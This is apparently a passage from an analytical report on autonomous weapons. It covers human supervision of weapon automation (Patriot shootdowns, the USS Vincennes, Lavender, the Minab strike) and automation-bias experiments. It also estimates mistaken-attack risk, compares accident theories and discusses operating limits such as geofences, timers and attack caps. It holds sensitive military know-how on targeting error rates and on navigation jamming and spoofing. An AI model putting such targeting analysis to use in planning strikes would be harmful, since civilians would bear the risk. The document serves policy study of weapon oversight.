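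Hawley also supports a larger role for people, but he is less hopeful than the Board that they can fill it. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the study, described a Patriot operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at staying alert while nothing happens, and operators who rarely control an engagement themselves are slower to see what has gone wrong and to take over. Hawley concludes that it is often unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, and says that such a system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

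After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This created a new problem, because a ballistic missile often arrives before permission can be given. Hawley says the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat, though luckily Iraq fired no more missiles at the areas Patriot defended.

### The USS Vincennes

If crews simply trust their machines less, they may reject correct information. In July 1988, during a gun battle with Iranian boats, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, say that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. The Navy's inquiry found that the ship's recorded data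 showed the aircraft climbing, while people in the operations room reported that it was descending towards them.

Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) nevertheless uses the Vincennes as a case of flawed software development. The two readings are compatible, since correct data are of little use if the display makes them easy to misread in battle. The crew in Kuwait accepted a wrong classification, while the crew in the Gulf overrode correct data. A supervisor therefore needs to know when the machine is likely to be right, rather than trusting or distrusting it in general.

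The Vincennes case is less relevant to a weapon whose operator can only veto attacks. An operator who wrongly distrusts such a weapon will usually waste a munition or let a target escape. The same mistake can kill people when the operator can also order an attack, or when the weapon is defending people against an incoming missile.

### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists call the Patriot crews' error "automation bias", the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. The opposite tendency, to reject good advice because a machine gave it, is "algorithm aversion". *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for both in 9,000 adults in nine countries.

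Each participant looked at pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and randomly varied whether the advice was correct.

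People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had about a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for people with a middling background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI. If so, a short introductory course could make an operator more credulous. But the study compared people who already had different backgrounds and did not train anyone. It also counted every change of answer, including sensible changes after correct advice, so its results measure reliance on AI more directly than error.

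In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They describe the results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

| Measure | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
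| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed their answer to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change their answer after correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last line is the most useful for judging a supervisor. It comes from a statistical model that covers only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for practice scores, age, sex and views of AI. The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, good or bad. On either measure, the cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public.

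Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. That seems too strong, because the count appears to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and about 44 per cent of all rounds included AI advice, which gives roughly 519 easier rounds with advice, almost exactly the total in the table.

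The result for wrong advice is encouraging, but supervising a weapon is harder. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it did not test alertness on a long watch. It also did not test whether people notice a problem when the machine gives no alert. Participants gave an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a Patriot crew starts from the machine's classification. The advice was also wrong about half the time. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate. An operator may therefore be badly prepared to catch the rare error of a weapon that is right 99% of the time.

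### Approval in name only

A person can approve every strike and still catch few errors, like the button-presser in Horowitz and Scharre's light-bulb example.

The most disputed example is Lavender, an Israeli decision-support system. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the army had used it to mark tens of thousands of men in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the report, the army knew that about 10 per cent of them had been marked by mistake, and staff often spent only about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that he was male. The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

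If the reported figures are right, the system would have wrongly marked about 100 of every 1,000 people approved as targets. Checking each target's sex would remove any women among them but none of the men. Such a review would miss most errors even if the reviewers were alert and had no bias towards the machine, because it wouldn't give them the facts they needed to disagree with it.

Based on later reporting by The Washington Post, Kahn and colleagues think the accounts of reviews lasting seconds were probably incorrect. They interpret Lavender's use as reflecting the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. This would shift responsibility to the commanders without necessarily reducing errors. An operator who follows a rule to accept doubtful targets isn't showing automation bias, and training the operator would not correct the rule.

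A large number of targets can produce the same result without any such rule. Kahn and colleagues report that with the Maven Smart System, the successor to Project Maven, twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than two thousand in the 2003 Iraq war. If the number of targets is the same, each person has about a hundred times as many to check, unless software does part of the checking. In the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

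No investigation has publicly shown that AI caused the strike on the school in Minab, and the Arms Control Association describes AI's role as unclear. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people. It explains that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless someone compared old and current satellite images.

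According to a later report, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency". If the sources are right, the software correctly flagged the problem, and people went ahead despite having the information they needed to stop.

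These accounts still rest largely on unnamed officials. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the Pentagon had not formally released its findings more than 120 days after the strike. According to Egypt Independent (2026), members of Congress said that the investigating officer had submitted an initial report in April and that Central Command had kept it since. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, whatever part software played.

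### Certification instead of supervision

Mary Cummings, a roboticist and former US Navy fighter pilot, doubts that last-minute supervision is worth much. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she points to research showing that people under time pressure fail to weigh all the relevant information. Her main example is from 1994, when American F-15 pilots patrolling northern Iraq mistook two American Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Someone on an American radar aircraft had cleared the Black Hawks to enter the area, but the controller speaking to the F-15s didn't know. One investigation counted 130 human errors in the incident.

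Cummings argues that people exercise the most meaningful control before an attack, when they decide which targets to strike and under what conditions. She proposes certification at two levels. Senior decision-makers would certify that the target is legitimate and set the conditions for attacking it. Manufacturers and the military would have to prove through rigorous tests that the weapon can identify such targets and respond to changes better than people could in similar circumstances. She would also end American arms manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

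Cummings acknowledged in 2019 that vision software based on machine learning did not meet this standard and that engineers did not know how to test it properly. She says the Tomahawk cruise missile does meet it when used against a fixed and well-mapped target, and that it errs only when people pick the wrong target or enter the wrong data. Minab shows how serious those mistakes can be, as does another of Cummings's own examples, the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which killed three journalists after a review failed to catch an error based on faulty maps. Moving the human decision to an earlier stage gives people more time, but they can still make or miss such errors.

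Tests found the Patriot's misclassification problem before the war, but the Army went to war without fully fixing it. Certification protects people only if someone can refuse to certify a weapon that commanders want, and if the certificate restricts where commanders may use it.

In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos argues for keeping a person in the decision. He describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. Ramos would welcome software that flags contradictions in such reports. He argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but that close combat on the ground requires judgement about intent and context that AI cannot supply.

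His story supports Cummings at least as well as it supports him, since an experienced human with good information made the mistake. A better reply to Cummings is that a certificate covers only the conditions that engineers tested, while a supervisor may be able to handle something they never thought of. But unusual situations are also the hardest to train for, as Hawley points out. Supervision is therefore most valuable where the operator has time and a source of information that the weapon lacks. Defence against ballistic missiles may offer neither, so most of the protection against errors there has to come from testing and from decisions made before anyone switches the system on.

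### Training, delay and warnings

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) recommend combining training, better design and better procedures, but the evidence for each is uneven.

After 2003, the Army changed Patriot training to cover incidents like the two shootdowns and to teach crews how to question the system's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley reported that the training was not much longer, that soldiers still left these jobs before they became truly proficient, and that similar errors still occurred in tests when events didn't follow the script. He wants crews to practise on difficult cases until they learn where the system fails. The West Point results are consistent with military education helping, but they don't prove it, because cadets differ from the public in many other ways.

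Forcing a delay would probably have saved the Tornado. The standby order before the F/A-18 shootdown also forced a delay, but it failed because the step that ended the delay also launched the missile. Ending a pause and firing should therefore require separate commands. Delay is also riskier for some weapons than others. A battery facing a ballistic missile may have no time to spare, whereas a loitering munition can often circle again while its operator looks at the target.

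Showing an operator how uncertain the machine is helps only if the information is accurate and the operator acts on it. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, even though that description had no connection in the experiment with whether the advice was correct. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the best designs make people check the machine's output independently, and that explanations which are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

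The reported alerts before Minab show that even an accurate warning may not be enough when commanders want speed. A warning that planners can ignore is a weaker safeguard than a rule that keeps a target off the list until someone has examined a recent image.

In the radar hunt, the video link would give the operator an independent check, which a screen showing only "hostile radar" and a confidence score would not. The operator would still need a wide enough view, time to look before the weapon dives, and a commander who accepts that some radars will survive because an operator had doubts.

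## How can the risk of a delegated mission be estimated?

Even an attentive operator will miss some mistaken attacks, and nobody can stop a munition that has no radio link. Before launch, the commander therefore needs an estimate of how much unintended harm the mission is likely to do and how bad the outcome could be.

### The parts of the estimate

Estimating the harm from mistaken identity starts with the number of non-targets the weapon will encounter. Multiplying this by the false-positive rate, the share of non-targets the weapon mistakes for targets, gives the average number of false targets. The weapon can attack only as many of these as it has warheads for, and fewer if someone stops it first. Multiplying the number of attacks by the average harm from each gives the expected harm.

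Strikes on valid targets can also kill bystanders, and in the radar hunt these deaths could easily make up most of the estimated toll. In trials, the munition in the briefing attacked 2 of 400 other transmitters, a false-positive rate of 0.5 per cent. Suppose there are two unknown civilian transmitters in the search area, and that hitting one would kill three people. The expected toll from mistaken identity is then at most 0.03 deaths (2 × 0.005 × 3). Suppose also that there is a 1 in 20 chance that displaced families are beside the radar the munition strikes, and that the strike would then kill six of them. That adds 0.3 expected deaths, ten times as many, and a better signal library would not prevent any of them.

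Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) focuses on how many mistakes an autonomous weapon could make. It sets legal questions aside and assumes that the weapon normally works. Scharre defines risk as the probability that a weapon stops behaving as its operator intended, combined with its "damage potential", the harm it could do before a person corrects it. Damage potential grows with the weapon's explosive power, ammunition, speed of attack and reach, and with the delay before anyone can intervene. Scharre compares four radar-hunting weapons that could all have the same seeker and the same fault.

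| Radar hunter | Who selects the radar | Time in the air | If the software takes civilian radars for hostile ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | The crew | About 4.5 minutes | It can hit one wrong radar, and the crew can stop firing |
| Harpy | The munition | Over 2.5 hours | Each can hit one wrong radar, and the crew may be unable to recall those already launched |
| Drone that needs approval (hypothetical) | The operator | Long enough to search a wide area | One missile may go astray before the operator halts the attacks |
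| Fully autonomous drone (hypothetical) | The drone | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | It can go on attacking until it has fired every missile |

A Harpy has more than 30 times as long as a HARM to come across a wrong radar, although each can destroy only one radar. Scharre concludes that an autonomous weapon always has a higher damage potential than an equivalent weapon that needs human approval. But he accepts that the autonomous weapon might fail less often, so it isn't necessarily riskier.

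The harm can also extend far beyond the people near the strike. Scharre imagines an armed drone on patrol during a crisis. The drone could correctly recognise an enemy radar, destroy it and start a war that neither government wanted.

### Rare targets in crowded areas

Suppose an area holds 10 radar vehicles, which are valid targets, and 990 other vehicles, which are not. A weapon that recognises vehicles by camera detects 95 per cent of valid targets and has a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. On average it flags 9.5 of the radar vehicles (10 × 0.95) and 9.9 of the others (990 × 0.01). If it attacks everything it flags, about half its attacks will be against the wrong vehicles, even though it classifies about 99 per cent of vehicles correctly. A single-use munition that dives on the first match has roughly an even chance of hitting the wrong vehicle.

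If the same weapon searches an area with only 40 other vehicles, it wrongly flags 0.4 vehicles on average, and about 96 per cent of the vehicles it flags are valid targets. To do equally well in the crowded area, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.04 per cent. Choosing the emptier area therefore improves the result as much as cutting the software's false-positive rate by a factor of 25.

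*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) defines recall as the share of valid objects that the system labels correctly, and precision as the share of labelled objects for which the label is correct. In the example, recall is 95 per cent in both areas, while precision falls from 96 per cent to 49. A manufacturer can measure recall before selling the weapon, but nobody can give its precision without knowing what else will be in the area.

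The average false-positive rate also hides differences between non-targets. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article in defence of autonomous weapons, notes that some anti-tank weapons may attack heavy construction vehicles because these match the target profile. Suppose 10 of the 990 vehicles are excavators, and the weapon mistakes 90 per cent of excavators for targets but only 0.1 per cent of the other vehicles. It still flags about ten false targets, an overall rate of 1 per cent. If the commander waits until the excavators have left, it flags only about one. A separate error rate for each kind of object likely to be present is therefore much more useful than an average.

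Non-targets are easy to undercount. A road that carries 300 vehicles an hour adds 600 to the total during a two-hour search. The software may also flag things that nobody thought to count. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a 2020 presentation in which an executive of a military sensor company praised an algorithm for distinguishing military from civilian vehicles. The presentation's video marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets.

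A commander must also ask whether the error rate applies to each object or to each look at it. If the weapon has a 1 per cent chance of error every time it examines a vehicle, and the errors are independent, ten looks at the same vehicle give nearly a 10 per cent chance of at least one mistake. In the crowded area, this would mean about 95 false targets instead of 10. If the software makes the same judgement about a vehicle at every look, the extra looks do not increase the risk.

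Scharre points out that a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting friendly forces, which sounds safe to most people, could mean hundreds of such attacks over millions of encounters. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 fit this pattern. The Defense Science Board estimated that the 60 deployed batteries could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft, so the system almost never failed per observation.

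### What a clean test record proves

Testers need many trials to show that an error is rare. Suppose a weapon meets *n* non-targets in trials and attacks none of them. The measured false-positive rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that the weapon attacks none of the *n* non-targets is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent as an upper bound on the true rate. That value is exactly *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), a formula used in the medical research paper *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*. For large *n* it is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

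Doctors know this shortcut as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports an operation with no complications. For a weapon, testers need about 3,000 clean trials to conclude that the false-positive rate is below 1 in 1,000. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,740 trials. If the engineers then change the software to fix the fault, strictly speaking the count starts again, because they have a new version.

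The bound means that a weapon with a true rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would get through 3,000 trials without a failure only about 5 per cent of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. If an army tests 20 weapons with that rate and buys the one with a clean record, that record may be due to chance. Even a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about one false target per mission, on average, in the area with 990 other vehicles.

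The briefing's 2 errors in 400 trials are a rate of 0.5 per cent, but the same method gives an upper bound of about 1.6 per cent, so the true rate could be three times the measured one. Both errors also involved an old marine radar at short range. If only four of the trials covered that situation, the munition failed half of them, and a commander near a harbour should worry more about that failure rate than about the average. Larwood and colleagues recommend looking for this kind of "persistent structure" in a system's errors as well as measuring its accuracy.

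*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) notes that the rule of three depends on independent trials. If testers fly past each of 30 vehicles 100 times, they have 3,000 results but have learned mostly about 30 vehicles. If the software gives the same answer on every pass of the same vehicle, *n* is effectively 30, and the upper bound is nearly 10 per cent. Simulation can supply thousands of different scenes cheaply, but only scenes that its programmers thought to include.

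The trials must also resemble the mission. For example, 3,000 summer trials without a failure cannot be used to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate in winter. How to validate the range of conditions in which a system is supposed to work is an open research question, according to Larwood and colleagues. Test results also go out of date. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists the risk that accuracy can decline as conditions drift away from those of the trials.

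### A hundred copies of the same fault

Suppose an army launches 100 identical munitions on a mission, each with a 1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong object. The errors may be independent, or the munitions may share a software fault that makes them all err in a situation that arises on 1 per cent of missions. The average is one wrong attack per mission in both cases.

| Outcome of a mission | Independent errors | One shared fault |
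|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong attacks | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no wrong attacks | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of five or more | 0.3% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 are wrong | Practically zero | 1% |

With the shared fault, the army would see nothing wrong on most missions and then make 100 wrong attacks at once. The long clean record beforehand could be misleading. For a fault that depends on the situation, 50 perfect missions of 100 flights each count as only 50 trials, so the rule of three puts the upper bound on the error rate at 6 per cent. Treating the 5,000 flights as separate trials would wrongly lower that bound to 0.06 per cent.

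Scharre gives a real example of such a fault, in which eight American F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific suffered total computer failure when they crossed the international date line. The Air Force nearly lost them. Everybody knew where the date line was, but testing had not revealed what crossing it would do to the software.

Human crews differ from one another, and Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of people would all make exactly the same mistake. This advantage is smaller when the crews rely on the same information. If a shared target list wrongly labels a school as a barracks, every crew that receives it could attack the school.

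Most weapons will have some errors of each kind, and testers can't easily tell in what proportion. An army can still limit the worst case. If it launches ten munitions at a time and can see what they hit before it launches more, a shared fault causes at most ten wrong attacks.

### Interacting systems and enemy action

These calculations assume that the surroundings don't react to the weapon, but in war they do. Scharre emphasises this and compares it to the American stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes. Regulators first blamed an automated sale that finished in 20 minutes instead of several hours, and the high-speed trading algorithms that responded to it. Other researchers disputed this account, and prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Scharre thinks that several causes probably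 combined and that the algorithms at least made the crash worse.

Opposing autonomous weapons could set each other off in a similar way, faster than their commanders could react. Tests can't measure this risk well because neither army will share its software with the other. Stock exchanges introduced "circuit breakers" that suspend trading when prices fall too fast, and these tripped more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015, but two armies at war have no equivalent body to suspend the fighting. Because trading programs can place orders all day, the analogy fits large swarms and drones that carry many missiles better than it fits the Harpy, which can attack only once.

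An enemy can also hack the weapon, send it false data or exploit its predictable behaviour. Suppose 1 in 10,000 ordinary scenes would fool the software. If the enemy finds out what such a scene looks like, it can create one every day, and the average error rate no longer describes the risk. The commander then needs to know how the weapon performs in the worst conditions that the enemy can arrange.

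### Can good organisations prevent accidents?

Safety researchers have long disputed how far organisations can control risks like these. In 1984 the sociologist Charles Perrow set out normal-accident theory, which holds that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that parts of the system affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that a failure spreads before anyone can contain it.

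Perrow's best-known case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979, which Scharre retells. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut down two cooling pumps. The emergency cooling failed because someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have revealed this. Another valve then stuck open, and its warning light failed. All this took 13 seconds, but the operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one.

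Supporters of high-reliability theory are more optimistic. They point to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people run dangerous operations with few accidents because they train constantly, watch for small failures and learn from them. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) reproduces the political scientist Scott Sagan's comparison of the theories.

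High-reliability and normal-accident theorists disagree about backups. Suppose engineers give the radar munition a camera to confirm what its receiver has found, and each sensor wrongly accepts 1 in 100 non-targets. If their errors are independent, both will accept only 1 in 10,000 non-targets. High-reliability theorists would count this as a large gain, but normal-accident theorists would reply that the sensors may fail for the same reason, that the extra parts can interact in unexpected ways, and that a commander who feels safer may approve the munition's use in a more crowded area.

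The theories also differ over priorities and learning. High-reliability theory requires an organisation to put safety first, but UNIDIR observes that a commander may choose radio silence over monitoring a weapon in order to surprise the enemy. Armies also have reasons to hide their mistakes. A count of accidents can miss useful warnings too. The day after a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado in 2003, an American F-16 pilot destroyed the radar of another Patriot battery that had locked on to the aircraft. Nobody died, so the incident doesn't appear in the count of friendly aircraft lost.

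The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, is good evidence for the optimists. According to congressional testimony that Scharre cites, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. In the 40 years after the programme began, the Navy lost one, which the programme had not certified. Scharre doubts that many armed services and countries could match such discipline. SUBSAFE's record also concerns accidents, so it is weak evidence about systems that an enemy is trying to make fail.

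The history of nuclear weapons can support either a low or a high estimate of the risk of unintended use. Nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon by accident or in error, but Scharre cites a Chatham House report that lists 13 occasions between 1962 and 2002 when someone might have used one by mistake.

Any risk above zero will eventually produce an accident if people take it often enough, so a commander learns little from being told that accidents are inevitable. With a risk of 1 in 10,000 per mission, the chance of at least one accident reaches 50 per cent after about 6,900 missions, which could take a month or a century depending on how often missions are carried out. More importantly for a commander, normal-accident theory implies that nobody can calculate the accident rate in advance if the accident will come from a combination of events that nobody has imagined.

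How much this matters depends on the weapon. A single munition with a fixed signal library has few parts that could interact in unexpected ways, and it can attack only once. A swarm that shares sensor data and reassigns targets in flight is much closer to the systems Perrow described. Both theories help explain the Patriot's accidents. Testers had found its tendency to misclassify aircraft years earlier, so a more careful organisation might have saved the Tornado. The events that led to the later loss of the F/A-18 would have been much harder to foresee.

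### Acceptable compared with what?

No weapon has an error rate of zero, so a commander has to compare the risk of a delegated mission with that of the alternatives. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* compares a precision-guided bomb with a small armed drone in a hypothetical attack on an enemy command centre in a city. The centre usually has five to ten civilians inside, and the example assumes that destroying it would justify up to 20 civilian deaths. The bomb would kill everyone inside. The drone would recognise the soldiers by their uniforms, but would probably also shoot three to five civilians, because its software mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. The article concludes that if the bomb is lawful then so is the drone, and that the attacker would have to choose the drone.

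The conclusion depends on the invented numbers. Armies know a bomb's effects from long experience, whereas the estimate of three to five deaths is only as reliable as the drone's trials around cleaners and office staff. The drone could also kill fewer civilians on average but more in the worst case, for example if a navigation fault took it into the building next door. Some critics would refuse to compare death totals at all, because the drone singles out the civilians it shoots. The article's counterargument is that the attacker directs both weapons at the same command centre. Its comparison leaves out other options, such as attacking at night, when fewer civilians would be there.

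To compare an autonomous weapon with a human crew, the commander needs both error rates under the same conditions, and armies rarely have either. Cummings writes in Technology and Society that people all too commonly misinterpret information about a suspected target and kill civilians or friendly forces. The human error rate is therefore well above zero, but that doesn't establish whether a particular weapon makes fewer errors.

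A lower error rate can still lead to more wrong attacks. Suppose crews choose the wrong target in 2 per cent of attacks and the weapon does so in 1 per cent. If the weapon is so cheap that the army makes 400 attacks with it instead of 100 with crews, the number of wrong attacks rises from two to four. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the extra attacks achieve and whether the army would have made them without the weapon.

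The commander can also decide not to attack. This spares the people near the target, but if the enemy's radars survive, more aircrew may die in the raid. The rule of proportionality does not specify how much civilian harm an advantage of this kind can justify.

Civilian regulators often sort risks into bands. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues adapt this idea using a framework from climate research. They derive a weapon's risk from the hazard it poses, the people and things exposed to it, their vulnerability and the existing safeguards, then place that risk in a grid of severity against likelihood. In their illustrative grid, major harm with a likelihood of up to 20 per cent counts as "low" risk, so a 1 in 6 chance of a massacre would get the same rating as a 1 in a million chance. Blanchard and colleagues present the grid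 as a starting point and acknowledge that critics have found faults in such tools, but a band this wide is an especially serious fault for weapons whose worst failures are rare.

Their proposal to account for the quality of the evidence would be more useful to a commander. If an estimate rests on weak knowledge, assessors should raise the risk rating, so that an apparently unlikely error may count as much as a likelier one that engineers understand well. The space shuttle shows why. After the Challenger disaster in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. NASA lost another shuttle fewer than 100 missions after Challenger.

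Blanchard and colleagues decline to say what level of risk is acceptable, noting that there is no consensus on the risks of these weapons and that any numbers could look arbitrary. They would leave the decision to a forum that includes armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations, but admit that it is hard to say whose tolerance of risk should count. In the radar hunt, for example, the people on the southern road bear much of the risk, but the commander will not consult them.

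CNA (2018), an American research organisation, suggests starting with less demanding missions in places where civilian casualties are less likely. This would let armed forces collect field data while putting fewer lives at risk, although good results at sea would be weak evidence of how a weapon would perform in a city. CNA also warns against treating compliance with rules as proof of safety, since early self-driving cars obeyed the rules of the road but still crashed because they didn't anticipate bad human driving.

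British safety regulation has a standard that doesn't need an agreed number for every case. People must reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", unless it is so high that nobody may take it or so small that it hardly matters. In the radar hunt, the commander could remove the southern road from the search area without losing much military advantage. By this standard, the expected 0.3 deaths would be unacceptable even if the commander thought the radar was worth them, because that small change to the plan could prevent most of them.

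## What limits can be set in advance, and can the weapon keep to them?

Operating limits are restrictions that people set before activating a weapon, and they work only if the weapon can measure what they restrict. A commander can remove the southern road from the search area in a few seconds at a planning screen, but the families on it are safer only if the munition can determine its position and turn back at the new boundary. A munition can measure time with a clock and position with a satellite receiver, but a radar-hunting munition has no sensor that can detect people asleep in the next building.

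The American Directive 3000.09 makes some of these limits a design requirement. Weapons must complete engagements within a "timeframe and geographic area" consistent with what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before it continues. A munition without a radio link can't get that input, so it has to end the engagement. The 2012 version mentioned only time, and the 2023 revision added geography. The directive gives no figures, so a ten-minute mission and a ten-hour mission can both comply.

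### The type of target

Limiting the type of target keeps a weapon away from objects whose legal status is doubtful. The operator loads fewer radar signatures on a Harpy-type munition, or switches off some of the categories that a camera-guided weapon's software is trained to recognise. The limit fails if the remaining profile also fits something civilian, as when the munition in the briefing attacked an old marine radar. It also fails if people set it too broadly, as they did with the Patriot software that misidentified the Tornado in 2003.

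The ICRC wants a stricter version of this limit. Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, an object can become a military objective through its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank qualifies by nature. A hill overlooking a road may qualify by location, a hotel that an army is about to requisition by purpose, and a school where soldiers are sleeping by use. In August 2026 the ICRC proposed restricting autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships, because the other kinds are more likely to have become civilian again by the time of the strike.

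This rule would allow the radar hunt. It would have forbidden the reported autonomous attack on a propane tank at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, because a petrol station isn't military by nature, even if soldiers refuel there. An armed group that fights from pickup trucks also owns very little that is military by nature, so a state fighting it could hardly use autonomous weapons against its vehicles. That may be the right result, since a pickup carrying a machine gun can look much like one carrying a ladder.

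The restriction wouldn't stop the sensor from misidentifying objects. A weapon confined to tanks would still attack an excavator that matched its target profile. Under Article 52, even an object that is military by nature is a lawful target only if destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. Destroying a tank that its crew abandoned months ago may offer none.

### Area and time

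A limit on area keeps the weapon out of places that nobody has assessed. Software compares the munition's position with a stored boundary, called a geofence, and turns the munition back at the edge. The position normally comes from satellite navigation. If jamming blocks the signal, the munition can switch to inertial sensors, which track its accelerations and turns, but their errors grow over time. The munition in the briefing can drift a kilometre in the ten minutes before it destroys itself. To be sure it stays inside a box of 6 by 8 kilometres, planners would have to keep it a kilometre inside every edge, which leaves 4 by 6 kilometres, half the original area.

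Spoofing, the sending of false navigation signals, is harder to deal with than jamming because the munition may not detect it. Its software could place it over farmland while it is flying over a town. Engineers can program the munition to stop searching when its satellite and inertial positions disagree, but an enemy who shifts the false position slowly enough can keep the difference within the inertial system's normal drift.

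The boundary must apply to the target as well as to the munition, since a munition inside the box can detect a radar outside it. If the munition measures the direction of a radar five kilometres away with an error of two degrees, the radar will appear about 175 metres to one side of its true position. The margin around a village just beyond the boundary must therefore allow for this error too.

Limits on duration reduce the risk that the commander's information goes out of date. A 1907 Hague convention forbade drifting contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving their users' control. Weapons can keep to a time limit more reliably than to most others, because clocks are cheap and an enemy can't easily interfere with them. The main difficulty is choosing how long the limit should be. Suppose surveillance covers ten kilometres of each road leading into the search area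 and shows no civilians there. A convoy travelling at 20 kilometres an hour from beyond that stretch needs at least half an hour to arrive, so the check supports a window of about 30 minutes, though it doesn't account for civilians already inside the search area, such as a farmer in a barn.

A timer also can't adjust to new information. If headquarters postpones the raid at eleven, a munition that has no radio and is set to search until a quarter past twelve will keep searching.

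### The number of attacks

A cap on the number of engagements limits the damage a repeated error can do. A single-use munition can engage only once. For a drone that can carry eight missiles, people can set a counter in software or load only two missiles, a limit that no software fault can override.

A limit on the number of attacks is harder to enforce in a swarm. Suppose a commander sends 20 munitions and allows five attacks. While the munitions can communicate, they can share a running total. If jamming cuts them off from one another, each has only its own count, and all 20 might attack. The safe solution is to arm only five or authorize only five in advance. The order should also say whether a second missile fired at the same target counts as another attack, because a drone that can't detect that its first missile destroyed a radar may fire again.

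### Civilians near the target

In the radar hunt, most of the expected harm came from strikes that hit the intended radar while civilians were beside it. The limit that most directly addresses this is a condition that no civilians are present. People can check this before launch, but civilians may arrive afterwards, so the check's reliability depends on the time limit set with it. Alternatively, the munition can carry a thermal camera and break off the attack if it detects people within a set distance.

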